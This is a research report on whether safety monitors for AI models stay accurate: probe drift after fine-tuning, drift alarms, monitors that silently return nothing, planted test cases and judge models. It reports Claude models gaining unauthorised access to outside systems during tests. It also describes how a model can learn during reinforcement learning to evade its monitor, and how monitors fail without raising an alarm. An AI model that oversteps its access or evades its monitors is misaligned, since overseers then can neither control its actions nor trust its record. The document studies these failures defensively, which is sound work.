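| Task | Median AUC before | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 points |
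| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 points |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 points |

For privacy probes on fine-tuned models, the rate of large drops is at least 82%, much higher than 57%. The privacy probes had 360 large drops, and all the quantized cases together had only 16, so at least 344 of the 420 fine-tuned privacy cases must have had one. The privacy probes also started with the lowest AUC, so a smaller fall was enough to take them below 0.70.

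AUC understates the practical loss for some tasks. The median high-stakes probe lost 0.014 of AUC but nearly 12 points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate. These recall figures are noisy because there are so few negative test prompts, but they matter more to operators than AUC does.

Duan suggests two reasons why the privacy probes did so badly. Personal information is a narrow property of a text, so detecting it may depend on directions in the activations that fine-tuning moves easily. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model to remove personal information. That training can't be the whole explanation, because in a later test the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC under each of three updates, including safety training. The refusal probes stayed fairly stable even after safety training. An operator therefore can't assume that only the probe closest to the new training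 needs checking.

### The signal moved

A fall in AUC could mean that the model no longer represents the distinction a probe was trained to detect, or that it now represents that distinction along a different direction. In a simplified case with two activations, harmful prompts might be at (1, 0) and harmless ones at (−1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) separates them perfectly. If an update rotates these points by 90 degrees, they move to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the old probe scores both at 0.5. A new probe with weights (0, 1) would separate them perfectly.

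To find out which had happened, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cases. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information was still in the activations.

Training a new probe takes labels, but Duan also found a repair that doesn't. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, then fits a map A that turns each new activation vector into an approximation of the old one:

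A φ_new(x) ≈ φ_old(x)

The frozen probe then reads A φ_new(x). In the simplified case, A would rotate everything back by 90 degrees.

Duan tried this realignment on 216 cases, of which 105 didn't need repair. It repaired all of the other 111. To count as repaired, a probe only had to recover half of its lost AUC, but the actual results were much better. Privacy probes returned to an AUC of 0.853–0.861 (0.855 before the update), and harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958 (0.951 before). These are the results for the best label-free version of the repair, and an operator without labels might not know which version that was. Using random maps or pairing the prompts wrongly made performance worse, so the repair does seem to depend on matching each prompt's old and new activations.

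Realignment needs access to the old model, and it corrects only for differences in how the old and new models represent the same prompt. The repaired probe will still be out of date if users have started to send different prompts or the operator has changed its definition of harmful. A network operator could try the same approach after an equipment change by running the old and new flow exporters on the same packets.

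Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would degrade the most, using only information available before the update. For a type of update absent from its training data, its predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. For an unfamiliar language model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, so the predictor added little in the situation most new users would face.

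### What small open models leave unknown

The leading companies' models are probably far larger than the two that Duan tested, and a larger model's activations could be either more or less stable under fine-tuning. Developers also make bigger changes than adding an adapter. A new generation of a model may have a different number of layers, with no obvious way to match them to the old ones. Realignment might still work, but Duan's experiments don't test that case.

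Duan's linear, last-token probes were also simpler than the Gemini probes, which combine information from many tokens and can be non-linear. In 12 cases where Duan also tested probes on the model's responses, those probes lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompts. Twelve cases are very few, but they give some reason to worry about monitors that check what a model writes. Duan's advice to revalidate probes after any fine-tuning seems sensible even with these gaps, because a check is a small burden compared with relying on a monitor that no longer works.

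### Confident and wrong

A stale monitor can remain confident, as Alalawi's intrusion classifiers did on new attacks. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from their embeddings, the vectors a language model computes to represent text, then added noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. The classifier's AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8.

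The classifier has the same form as Duan's probes, so noise ε in an embedding adds w · ε to the weighted sum. That might move a toxic comment's sum from 2 to −3, and the classifier would then give the comment a 95% chance of being harmless. Noise can change the sign of the sum without bringing it closer to zero, where the classifier would be uncertain.

These results concern a monitor, but the drift is simulated and was probably much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe the damaging noise as 2% of the embedding's length, or a rotation of about one degree. But their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 coordinates. That noise has a total length of about 0.02 · √896 = 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, and rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees. If the experiment followed the formula, it doesn't show that a tiny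 change can ruin a classifier.

Sahoo and colleagues themselves warn that real updates may cause different drift. The real updates in Duan's study usually did much less damage, and most of it was reversible, which it wouldn't have been if each prompt had received its own random noise.

A drop in average confidence from 0.85 to 0.73 is also large, and an operator who compared a thousand recent scores with a reference window would probably detect it.

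Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that safety training makes a model's embeddings harder to classify. They compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruction-tuned model of 4 billion, so the difference could be due to model size.

### Settings that silence a monitor

A monitor can also fail because of how its operator configured it. Some monitors are reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer. If the output limit is too low, the model reaches it while still reasoning and returns nothing. The surrounding software may then record a default score as if the monitor had judged the prompt.

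Leong tested three such models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a limit of 16 tokens. None returned a valid score for any of 100 prompts. o3 returned valid scores for half of the benign prompts at a limit of 46 tokens, but needed a limit of 117 to do the same for harmful prompts with an adversarial ending. A limit that worked well enough on benign prompts could therefore fail on attacks. The harmful prompts also differed in length, so their harmfulness may not explain the gap. Counting empty answers would reveal this problem without a drift test.

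In another case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic didn't run its classifiers for biological and chemical weapons on traffic from its human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. This was a gap in coverage, not drift, and a drift detector that used only the monitor's scores would have had no data from these conversations.

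### What developers and reviewers have disclosed

Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini, but its paper reports tests on prepared datasets, not how the probes' accuracy changed after deployment. Anthropic has published more about how it searches for misbehaviour by its own models.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. An early search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four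 incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, this result would show with 95% confidence only that the search finds at least 47% of them. They weren't a random sample, because Anthropic knew about them before it designed the larger search.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of AI, with sections on evaluations of its offline monitors and on important limitations. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the part on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities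 were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review offers an informed opinion and does not measure how well the monitors work. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

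Outside evaluators may get closer access in future. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check the companies' claims about their monitors. They treat coverage, meaning that monitors run wherever a company uses its models internally, as a separate claim from the monitors' ability to detect a rogue AI system. That seems right, since even a perfect classifier would have missed the contractor traffic. Monika_j and Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

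### Where AI monitoring differs from network monitoring

Developers know when they update their own models, while a traffic classifier's operator usually doesn't know when a service replaces its certificates. A developer can therefore check the probes before releasing an update. It can also reuse its old labelled prompts, because a request for help with a cyberattack is still harmful when sent to a new model. But if a monitor classifies the model's own behaviour, somebody has to label new responses, because the updated model will behave differently.

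People and other models can also read the text that an AI monitor checks, as Claude did with the 9.2 million transcripts, so labels are much easier to get than for encrypted traffic. Reading the text doesn't always settle the label, because a security researcher and a criminal may ask the same question.

The worst cases may be far rarer, however. Anthropic looked for one serious kind of harmful behaviour in 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, or about one in 120 million. This isn't the rate of harmful behaviour in general, because the search covered only one kind and most of the transcripts probably gave the models no chance to commit it. Even if one case in a million were harmful, a KS test on all scores would need windows of about 3.7 trillion cases to detect a complete change in the harmful ones. Common kinds of misuse, such as abusive language, are much easier to track.

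Finally, a language model can learn to evade its monitor during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. Attackers may learn to evade a traffic classifier, but the network itself doesn't. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 ways to cheat on a task, and training penalises the model whenever the monitor flags one. The model will tend to drop those 90 and keep the other ten, which would reduce the monitor's recall on the remaining cheating to zero even though nobody has changed the monitor or tried to defeat it.

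*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for Anthropic's training environments that the company modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. This doesn't show that a model had learned to evade a monitor, but if one did, the alert rate would fall, just as it would if the model had stopped misbehaving.

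## Do the same drift alarms work on AI monitors?

Drift alarms can detect a large change in the prompts an AI monitor receives, but there is much less evidence that they can detect when the monitor has become less accurate. In the main test, Leong applied a KS test to the scores of four safety classifiers.

### Four classifiers and five kinds of shift

Two of the classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small text models with 86 million parameters each. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters. All four score each prompt from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be unsafe.

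Every test stream began with 500 harmless prompts. The next 300 were of one kind:

- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
- prompts rewritten in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages inside long, harmless conversations
- real jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with a suffix that an automated search had optimised to fool a classifier

The detector used the first 100 or 200 scores as a fixed reference window. After each new prompt, it compared this window with an equal number of the most recent scores.

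Each stream therefore involves hundreds of overlapping tests, so the usual critical value would give too many false alarms. Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest KS statistic in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. For Llama Guard with windows of 200, the threshold was 0.163, compared with 0.136 from the formula for a single test. The threshold is imprecise because it depends on the few most extreme of the 50 streams.

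There were 800 runs, with 20 random seeds and two window sizes for each combination of classifier and shift. A run counted as a detection if the detector raised an alarm after the shift began and raised no alarm on a separate stream of 500 harmless prompts. The detector caught 694 shifts, or 86.8%. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with windows of 100 and 45.6 with windows of 200.

The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, not missed shifts. In 68 of them the alarm came before the shift, and in 45 the harmless stream also set off an alarm (seven runs had both problems).

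False alarm rates on the harmless streams ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. At the average rate of 5.6% per 500 prompts, a service with a million prompts a day would get over 100 false alarms in that time. The rates on fresh traffic could be higher, because the harmless streams shared prompts with the streams used to set the thresholds.

### How the delay varied

The table shows the average number of shifted prompts before an alarm, over both window sizes:

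| | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long conversations | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The shortest delays are close to the minimum this detector allows. With windows of 100, each new prompt replaces 1% of the recent window, so the KS statistic can rise by at most 0.01 per prompt. In a later test with DeBERTa, the threshold was 0.292, so an alarm could take up to 30 prompts even if every new score was higher than every old one. Longer delays mean that many shifted prompts scored about the same as harmless prompts.

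Llama Guard and ShieldGemma reacted slowly to paraphrases and quickly to suffixes, while DeBERTa did the opposite. Text-Moderation has the same architecture and size as DeBERTa but didn't behave like it. Leong also looked for a simple predictor of the delay. The spread of scores on harmless prompts correlated with the delay at 0.97 across the four classifiers, but at only 0.21 among six DeBERTa-type models. An operator therefore has to test the alarm on its own classifier.

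### What the alarms responded to

Leong stresses that the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the test measures how quickly the detector picks up a change in the mix of prompts, not a loss of accuracy. A perfect classifier would score every harmless prompt 0 and every harmful one 1, which would trigger the alarm as early as possible, so a quick alarm is partly a sign that the classifier still works. When DeBERTa wrongly gave altered prompts low scores, its own drift monitor nearly always missed them.

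An alarm needn't involve harmful content. In the experiment, Leong's software accidentally cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long conversations. The detector still raised an alarm in every run.

The paraphrases and Singlish prompts had a different flaw. The model that rewrote them sometimes refused, and its refusal went into the stream in place of the rewritten prompt. This affected about 14–20% of the paraphrases and 20–30% of the Singlish prompts that Leong reviewed. In a small check, removing the paraphrases identified as refusals barely changed the delays.

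A jump from harmless prompts to almost entirely harmful ones is also far larger than most operators would see. Leong simulated smaller shifts by mixing a constant share of shifted scores into harmless ones. With windows of 100, the KS test detected the shift at least 80% of the time only when the share reached 20%. At 12%, it detected 55% of the shifts, after about 1,400 prompts on average.

A method called CUSUM did better. It adds up how far each score exceeds its usual level, minus a small allowance, and resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative, so small excesses can add up over many prompts. CUSUM detected a share of 4% after about 930 prompts. Detection would probably be harder on real traffic, because the simulation drew its scores from a bell curve and started each detector exactly when the shift began. Even 4% is a large share for serious misuse, and for rarer attacks the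 limit on detecting changes in a rare class soon applies.

A larger reference window is an easy way to improve detection. In a test where the shifted share rose gradually to 30%, the KS test detected 4 of 10 shifts with 100 reference scores and all 10 with 500, because the larger sample allowed a threshold of 0.187 instead of 0.292. Leong had earlier reported that a sequential betting test was better at detecting small shifted shares, but withdrew the claim after finding that the betting test's advantage came from having more reference data. With equal reference data, the KS test also detected sudden shifts faster, taking an average of 27.5 prompts compared with 35.7 for the betting test.

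### Do other studies find the same?

*Regime-Conditional Verification* gives partial support. Its researchers ran Llama Guard 3 on ordinary traffic and gradually added prompts and responses from one of ten harm categories. The category's share rose from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. A KS test on the classifier's scores detected all 100 of these campaigns and raised no false alarms on 90 clean streams. (The clean streams were all versions of one stream, so they are weaker evidence than 90 separate ones.)

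This is a more realistic test than a sudden jump, and the classifier did miss some of the unsafe items. But the alarm came late. At the first alarm, the new category's median share was 13.4%, and about 570 of its items would already have passed through the classifier.

The researchers' own monitor is a set of probes trained on Llama Guard's activations to estimate whether each of its verdicts is wrong. It raised its first alarm at a median share of 11.5%, slightly earlier than the KS test, but it also raised false alarms on 14 of the 90 clean streams.

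ATC, the confidence-based estimate of accuracy, raised an alarm on every clean stream. The share of low-confidence items rose from 6.1% during calibration to 7.3% in the later clean traffic, and the sequential test flagged this small increase as drift. Under a stricter limit on false alarms, ATC still raised them on 87 of 90 streams when the threshold was set one way, but on only 8 when it was set another way.

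Many of the alarms from the researchers' own monitor led to little improvement. After each alarm, they labelled a median of 600 items to retrain and test the probes that correct Llama Guard's verdicts. They accepted an update in 79 of 100 cases, but recall improved in only 44 of them, and the median gain across the 79 was 1.4 percentage points.

Repeated attacks also made the alarm less sensitive. After each successful repair, the researchers added the latest harm category to the reference data. In two of five sequences of attacks, a later attack raised no alarm because the reference data was already 43% attack material in one case and 54% in the other. Nobody labelled any data in those two cases, so it isn't known how much harm the classifier missed.

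Toxicity moderation provides evidence against relying on scores to detect drift. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier on earlier comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on comments from 2017. The share of all comments that were toxic but missed rose by 1.2 percentage points, but the average toxicity score changed by only 0.0007 and the share of flagged comments by only 0.1 percentage points. Only the monitors that used human annotations raised an alarm. Monitors that tracked the average score, the share of flagged comments, the classifier's uncertainty or the overall text did not.

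The undetected loss was fairly small. About half of the test comments were toxic, so if the earlier data had the same balance, recall fell by about 2.5 points. Xin and colleagues also didn't run a KS test, which might have detected a change in the shape of the score distribution that didn't affect its average.

Their second experiment involved a larger shift, from ordinary toxic comments to hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The share of toxic comments missed rose by 13.1 points, and this time the average score, the share of flagged comments and the uncertainty all set off alarms. The monitor that used only the text stayed just below its threshold. Scores may therefore reveal severe failures but miss mild ones, though two experiments are too few to show how severe a failure must be before scores reveal it.

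Drift alarms may rarely be needed on some traffic. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a jailbreak detector on traffic that changed over time. A version trained only on the first month still caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 99.8% for a version retrained every week. An operator who retrained after every harmless change in such traffic would gain little.

There is even less evidence that drift alarms work for probes on a deployed language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* concludes that making probes robust to distribution shift remains difficult, and Duan measured how much probe performance drops after a model update. Neither tested whether a drift alarm would have detected the drop.

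### False alarms on mixed traffic

Leong set the thresholds using a single dataset of harmless prompts, WildGuardMix. Real users also ask for code, write stories and hold long conversations, and a classifier gives each kind of prompt slightly different scores. To test the effect, Leong built a more varied set of 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources and scored them with DeBERTa.

The KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The detector was working as designed, since the scores did differ from the reference, but the difference was ordinary variety that the original threshold didn't allow for. When Leong recalibrated the threshold on the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%.

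Creative writing caused most of the problems. DeBERTa wrongly scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed these before the test. The remaining creative prompts still had scores unusual enough to set off alarms. An operator can't remove its classifier's mistakes in advance, so the scores on real traffic would vary even more.

A detector recalibrated to tolerate more variety needs a larger shift before it raises an alarm. The calibration traffic also has to be free of attacks, or the detector will treat them as normal.

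It isn't clear whether CUSUM would perform better. In one of Leong's runs, its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic reached 100%. In another run of nominally the same experiment, the rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong could not reconcile the two results and does not claim that CUSUM is robust.

### Reweighting old examples

Leong also tried to adapt the classifiers after an alarm without using new labels. The method, weighted conformal prediction, replaces each verdict with a set of possible labels. It uses labelled examples from before the shift to determine how large the sets must be for about 90% of them to contain the correct label, a percentage called coverage. If a set contains both "harmless" and "harmful", or neither, the classifier abstains.

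Coverage fell sharply after a shift. On paraphrased prompts it dropped from around 90% to 40% or less for all four classifiers. Reweighting tries to restore it by giving more influence to old examples that resemble the new traffic:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

If one kind of prompt has grown from 10% of traffic to 30%, each old example of that kind gets a weight of 3. The true ratio is unknown, so Leong trained a logistic model to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings and used the model's odds to estimate it.

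This failed for three of the four classifiers. Llama Guard's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and there were only a few hundred examples. With so many dimensions, a linear model can separate almost any two small groups perfectly, even if they come from the same source. The model gave every old example a probability of nearly 1 of being old, so each estimated ratio was close to zero. Leong had limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10, so practically every old example got the same weight of 0.1, and the weighting had almost no effect.

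A common check on weights makes this failure look like success. The effective sample size is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

and a high value normally means that the estimate doesn't depend on just a few examples. With 300 equal weights it is 300, the highest possible value, which here means that the method has learned nothing about which examples matter.

To check the explanation, Leong randomly split Text-Moderation's embeddings of harmless prompts into two groups, so there was no shift between them. The logistic model separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training examples because it had memorised them. On held-out examples its AUC was 0.53, close to guessing. Only 30% of the weights fell to the minimum in this test, so a real shift makes the problem worse.

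Reducing the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they varied most raised coverage on real jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights became useless again at 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights were useless at 128. Leong measured this recovery only for jailbreaks.

Higher coverage doesn't necessarily make a classifier more useful. A system that always answered "harmless or harmful" would have 100% coverage but never decide between the two. Leong didn't measure how often the adapted classifiers abstained. DeBERTa's coverage on jailbreaks rose to 98.5%, above the 91% it had before the shift, which suggests its prediction sets had become too large.

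The data also didn't suit the method, because all the old labelled examples were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful. Reweighting the harmless examples can't provide information about how the classifier scores harmful prompts.

### Missing answers recorded as scores

All these methods assume that each score is a real judgement, but reasoning models can use up their output limit before they answer. At Leong's limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this on every prompt. With a limit of 500 tokens, all three separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

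Leong's software recorded an empty answer as 1.0, the most unsafe score. In an early comparison, 12 of 31 models therefore seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous, including the harmless ones. Leong first suspected that the models' training was the cause. A second run with at least 200 tokens covered nine of the 12 and one other model, and all ten gave harmless prompts an average score of 0.0. But GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini still returned no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts, so missing answers can be concentrated in the cases that matter.

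A drift test may not detect this fault. If the fault exists from the start, the reference and recent windows both contain the same default score, and the KS statistic stays at zero. If it appears later, the result depends on the default score. With a default of 1.0, the scores jump and the test raises an alarm, but the operator may look for a change in its users rather than in its settings.

A default score of 0 is more dangerous because it makes a missing answer look like a safe prompt. With enough tokens, o4-mini gave harmless prompts an average score of 0.000 and harmful ones 1.000. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful and a new token limit leaves every answer empty. Only the harmful prompts' scores change, because they fall to 0, so the KS statistic rises to about 0.01. That is far below any of Leong's thresholds, so no alarm would go off even though the monitor had stopped working completely.

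Other researchers have run into the same problem outside safety monitoring, so it is unlikely to be specific to Leong's set-up. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of models' environmental decisions, tight token limits left about 95% of two reasoning models' responses unreadable. Limits far above 16 tokens can also fail. In one experiment in *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), 42 of 234 responses were empty at a limit of 1,536 tokens. In another, the same limit left 36% to 50% of responses empty. Raising it to 4,096, with one retry at 8,192, reduced this to between 1.8% and 5.4%.

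An operator should therefore check that the monitor's scores are valid before testing them for drift. The simplest check counts empty and unreadable answers separately and never converts them to a score. *Beyond the greenwash* also describes a repair that lets the model finish reasoning and then prompts it for its choice in a fixed format. The repair brought the share of usable answers to at least 96%, and a tag on each answer records how it was obtained.

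Some monitors can give an earlier warning. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a system for language models that choose between fixed options. Alongside its drift tests, the system tracks how much probability the model assigns to the permitted answers. If that probability falls, the model is becoming more likely to produce something else, even if its answers are still readable.

When some answers are missing, an operator can still calculate how much they could change the result. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) recalculates results for models that judge mathematical solutions, counting every unfinished judgement as an approval. If a safety monitor flags 20 of 1,000 prompts and returns nothing for 50, the true number of flags could be anywhere from 20 to 70. A drift test on the other 950 scores can't narrow that range.

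## What can replace missing labels for an AI monitor?

An operator who can't label much real traffic has five partial substitutes: planted test cases, a stronger model's verdicts, disagreement between monitors, incident reports, and a new test after every model update. They miss different things, so they work better together. The hardest failure to find is a new kind of harm that both the monitor and the stronger model miss.

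### Planted test cases

A planted case is a prompt or transcript whose correct label the operator knows. The operator sends it through the live system and checks whether the monitor flags it, much as a network team might stage an attack on its own network.

If a monitor flags 180 of 200 planted harmful cases, its estimated recall is 90%, with a standard error of

√(0.9 · 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021

or about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a serious loss. Suppose the operator raises an alarm when the monitor misses 28 or more of the 200. If recall is still 90%, a false alarm has a chance of less than 5%, and if recall has fallen to 80%, the alarm goes off about 99% of the time. In the earlier example with 0.1% attacks, detecting the same fall by labelling random unflagged flows took around 90,000 labels.

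A perfect test result also leaves some uncertainty about the miss rate. A monitor that misses 1% of cases has a 4.9% chance of catching 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰), so an operator who sees no misses in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%.

Both calculations treat the planted cases as a random sample of real misuse, but the cases include only what their writers thought of. Suppose 200 cases cover ten kinds of misuse equally, and the monitor catches nine kinds every time and the tenth never. It flags 180 of the 200, for a measured recall of 90%. If the tenth kind makes up half of real misuse, recall in deployment is 50%.

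The problem is worst when the test cases come from the detector's own rules. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) generates rules for detecting attacks in security logs and tests each rule on a log line built from that rule's first keyword. Every rule passes, but according to the paper this confirms only that the software runs. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that records AI agents' actions and removes passwords and other credentials from the records. It removed all 14 planted credentials, but their formats matched the scanner's rules. Even if the 14 had been a random sample of real credentials, the result would show with 95% confidence only that recall is at least 81%.

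Detection rates can differ greatly between easy and hard planted cases. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) planted bad reports to test a system of automated checks. The checks caught all the obviously bad ones, such as an impossible yield of 999,999%. At first they caught only 33% of reports that were out of date or otherwise subtly wrong, and 67% of those that mixed real data with false conclusions. (Each group has five cases, which can't give exactly 33% or 67%, so the first test probably used fewer.) The checks caught everything after 163 rounds of development, but the developers had improved them during those rounds, so the final score is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of bad reports.

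Planted cases have an advantage over any statistical estimate because they test the whole route from the user to the alert. A few harmful prompts sent through Anthropic's contractor platforms would have shown that the filters there were off. Such prompts would also expose a token limit that makes a monitor return empty answers.

### A stronger model as judge

A judge is a language model that reads a case and decides whether it is harmful. It can be slower and more expensive than the monitor because it reads only a sample of the cases. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a call to a strong judge cost about $0.0016 for 600 tokens of input, so judging 10,000 cases of that length would cost about $16. Longer conversations would cost more.

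LLM judges can agree with people fairly well. *Regime-Conditional Verification* used GPT-5-Nano to apply a written safety policy and compared its verdicts with human labels on two datasets. Raw agreement was about 92% on the first and 93% on the second. The κ scores, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.84 and 0.77. The second dataset has a lower κ despite its higher raw agreement because chance alone would produce more agreement there.

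An automated judge can agree with a human on most responses and still give a very wrong estimate of how many are unsafe. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a human annotator checked 855 pairs of responses from AI agents with and without stored memories. Among the responses that used memory, the judge flagged 175 of the 177 that the annotator considered unsafe, but also 112 that the annotator considered safe. It therefore rated 34% of these responses unsafe, compared with the annotator's 21%.

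Judge models can also become less accurate when the outputs they grade change. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's outputs could make a judge miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the outputs of models under attack and found that many performed close to random guessing. If an operator replaces human labels with a judge's verdicts, the judge may therefore fail on the same unusual traffic as the monitor.

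### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

Prediction-powered estimation uses a small human sample to correct the judge's average error. The judge gives a verdict, 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, on many cases. People label a small random sample, which the judge also scores. Then

estimate = average judge verdict on the many cases + average of (human − judge) on the small sample

Suppose a judge flags 14% of 10,000 conversations. People label another 1,000 and find 100 harmful ones. The judge flags 95 of those 100 and 45 harmless conversations, 140 in all. The average difference between the human labels and the judge's is (100 − 140)/1,000, or −4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the harmful share is 10%.

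Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate, which one can write as

p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − θ)²]/m

Here θ is the true share of harmful cases, p is the share the judge flags, d is the share on which judge and human disagree, and n and m are the sizes of the large and small samples. In the example, the standard error is 0.78 percentage points, compared with 0.95 using the 1,000 human labels alone. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore reduces the standard error as much as adding about 490 human labels would.

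The estimate is correct on average, even if the judge is poor, as long as the human-labeled sample is drawn at random from the same traffic. Labels from last year would correct for the judge's errors on last year's traffic, which may differ from its errors on current traffic. The method also assumes the human labels are correct. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) says that expert ratings remain the standard in safety assessment, and a hurried reviewer may not meet that standard.

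### When the correction gains little

A judge that catches every failure can still add almost nothing to the human labels if it raises too many false alarms. *Remembering More, Risking More* also used its judge to identify failures caused by the agent's memory. The judge found all 81, but it wrongly flagged another 80 cases. By the formula above, even unlimited verdicts from this judge would help only as much as about 1% more human labels.

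Giving the judge less weight helps. If the operator multiplies every verdict by about 0.5 in both parts of the estimate, the same judge becomes worth 82% more labels. With the best possible weight and unlimited verdicts, the human labels count as if there were

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this factor can't exceed two if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In the paper's experiments, savings above a factor of two were rare and appeared only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. These results are fairly encouraging for an operator who checks a small probe with a leading model, but discouraging for a company whose monitor is already the best model it has.

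They also show that a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. This matters most for rare harms. If 0.1% of cases are harmful, a judge that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest agrees with people 99% of the time. Giving its verdicts full weight would make the estimate's variance ten times larger than using human labels alone. With the best weight, the verdicts would help only as much as 9% more human labels. The judge would have to cut its false-positive rate to 0.01% for each human label to be as useful as seven without the judge.

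For rare harms, a judge is probably more useful for choosing which unflagged cases people should read, as long as every case has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

### Monitoring the error rate over time

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn the corrected estimate into an alarm. At each step, the method receives one labelled case and 15 unlabelled cases, which a second model labels. It computes a lower bound on the deployed model's average error rate since monitoring began, and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how often the operator checks or how inaccurate the second model is.

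Their language-model test used a small model that answers questions. They gave it harder questions from step 200, and its average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. With human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. Adding a judge moved the alarm to about step 500, cutting the delay from about 250 steps to 220. This used about 30 fewer human labels but required about 7,500 verdicts from the judge.

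The alarm came earlier with a better judge. It came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the weakest judge. When the method always gave the weakest judge full weight, the alarm came at step 528, hardly any earlier than with labels alone. This is partly because the corrected estimate can fall below 0 or above 1 at a single step, so the method has to use wider bounds. A weak judge may not reduce the variance enough to make up for this.

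In an image-classification test, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. With one true label per step, the alarm came at about step 800. Adding a second model's labels brought it forward to about step 760. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm, so detection depended mostly on the one true label per step.

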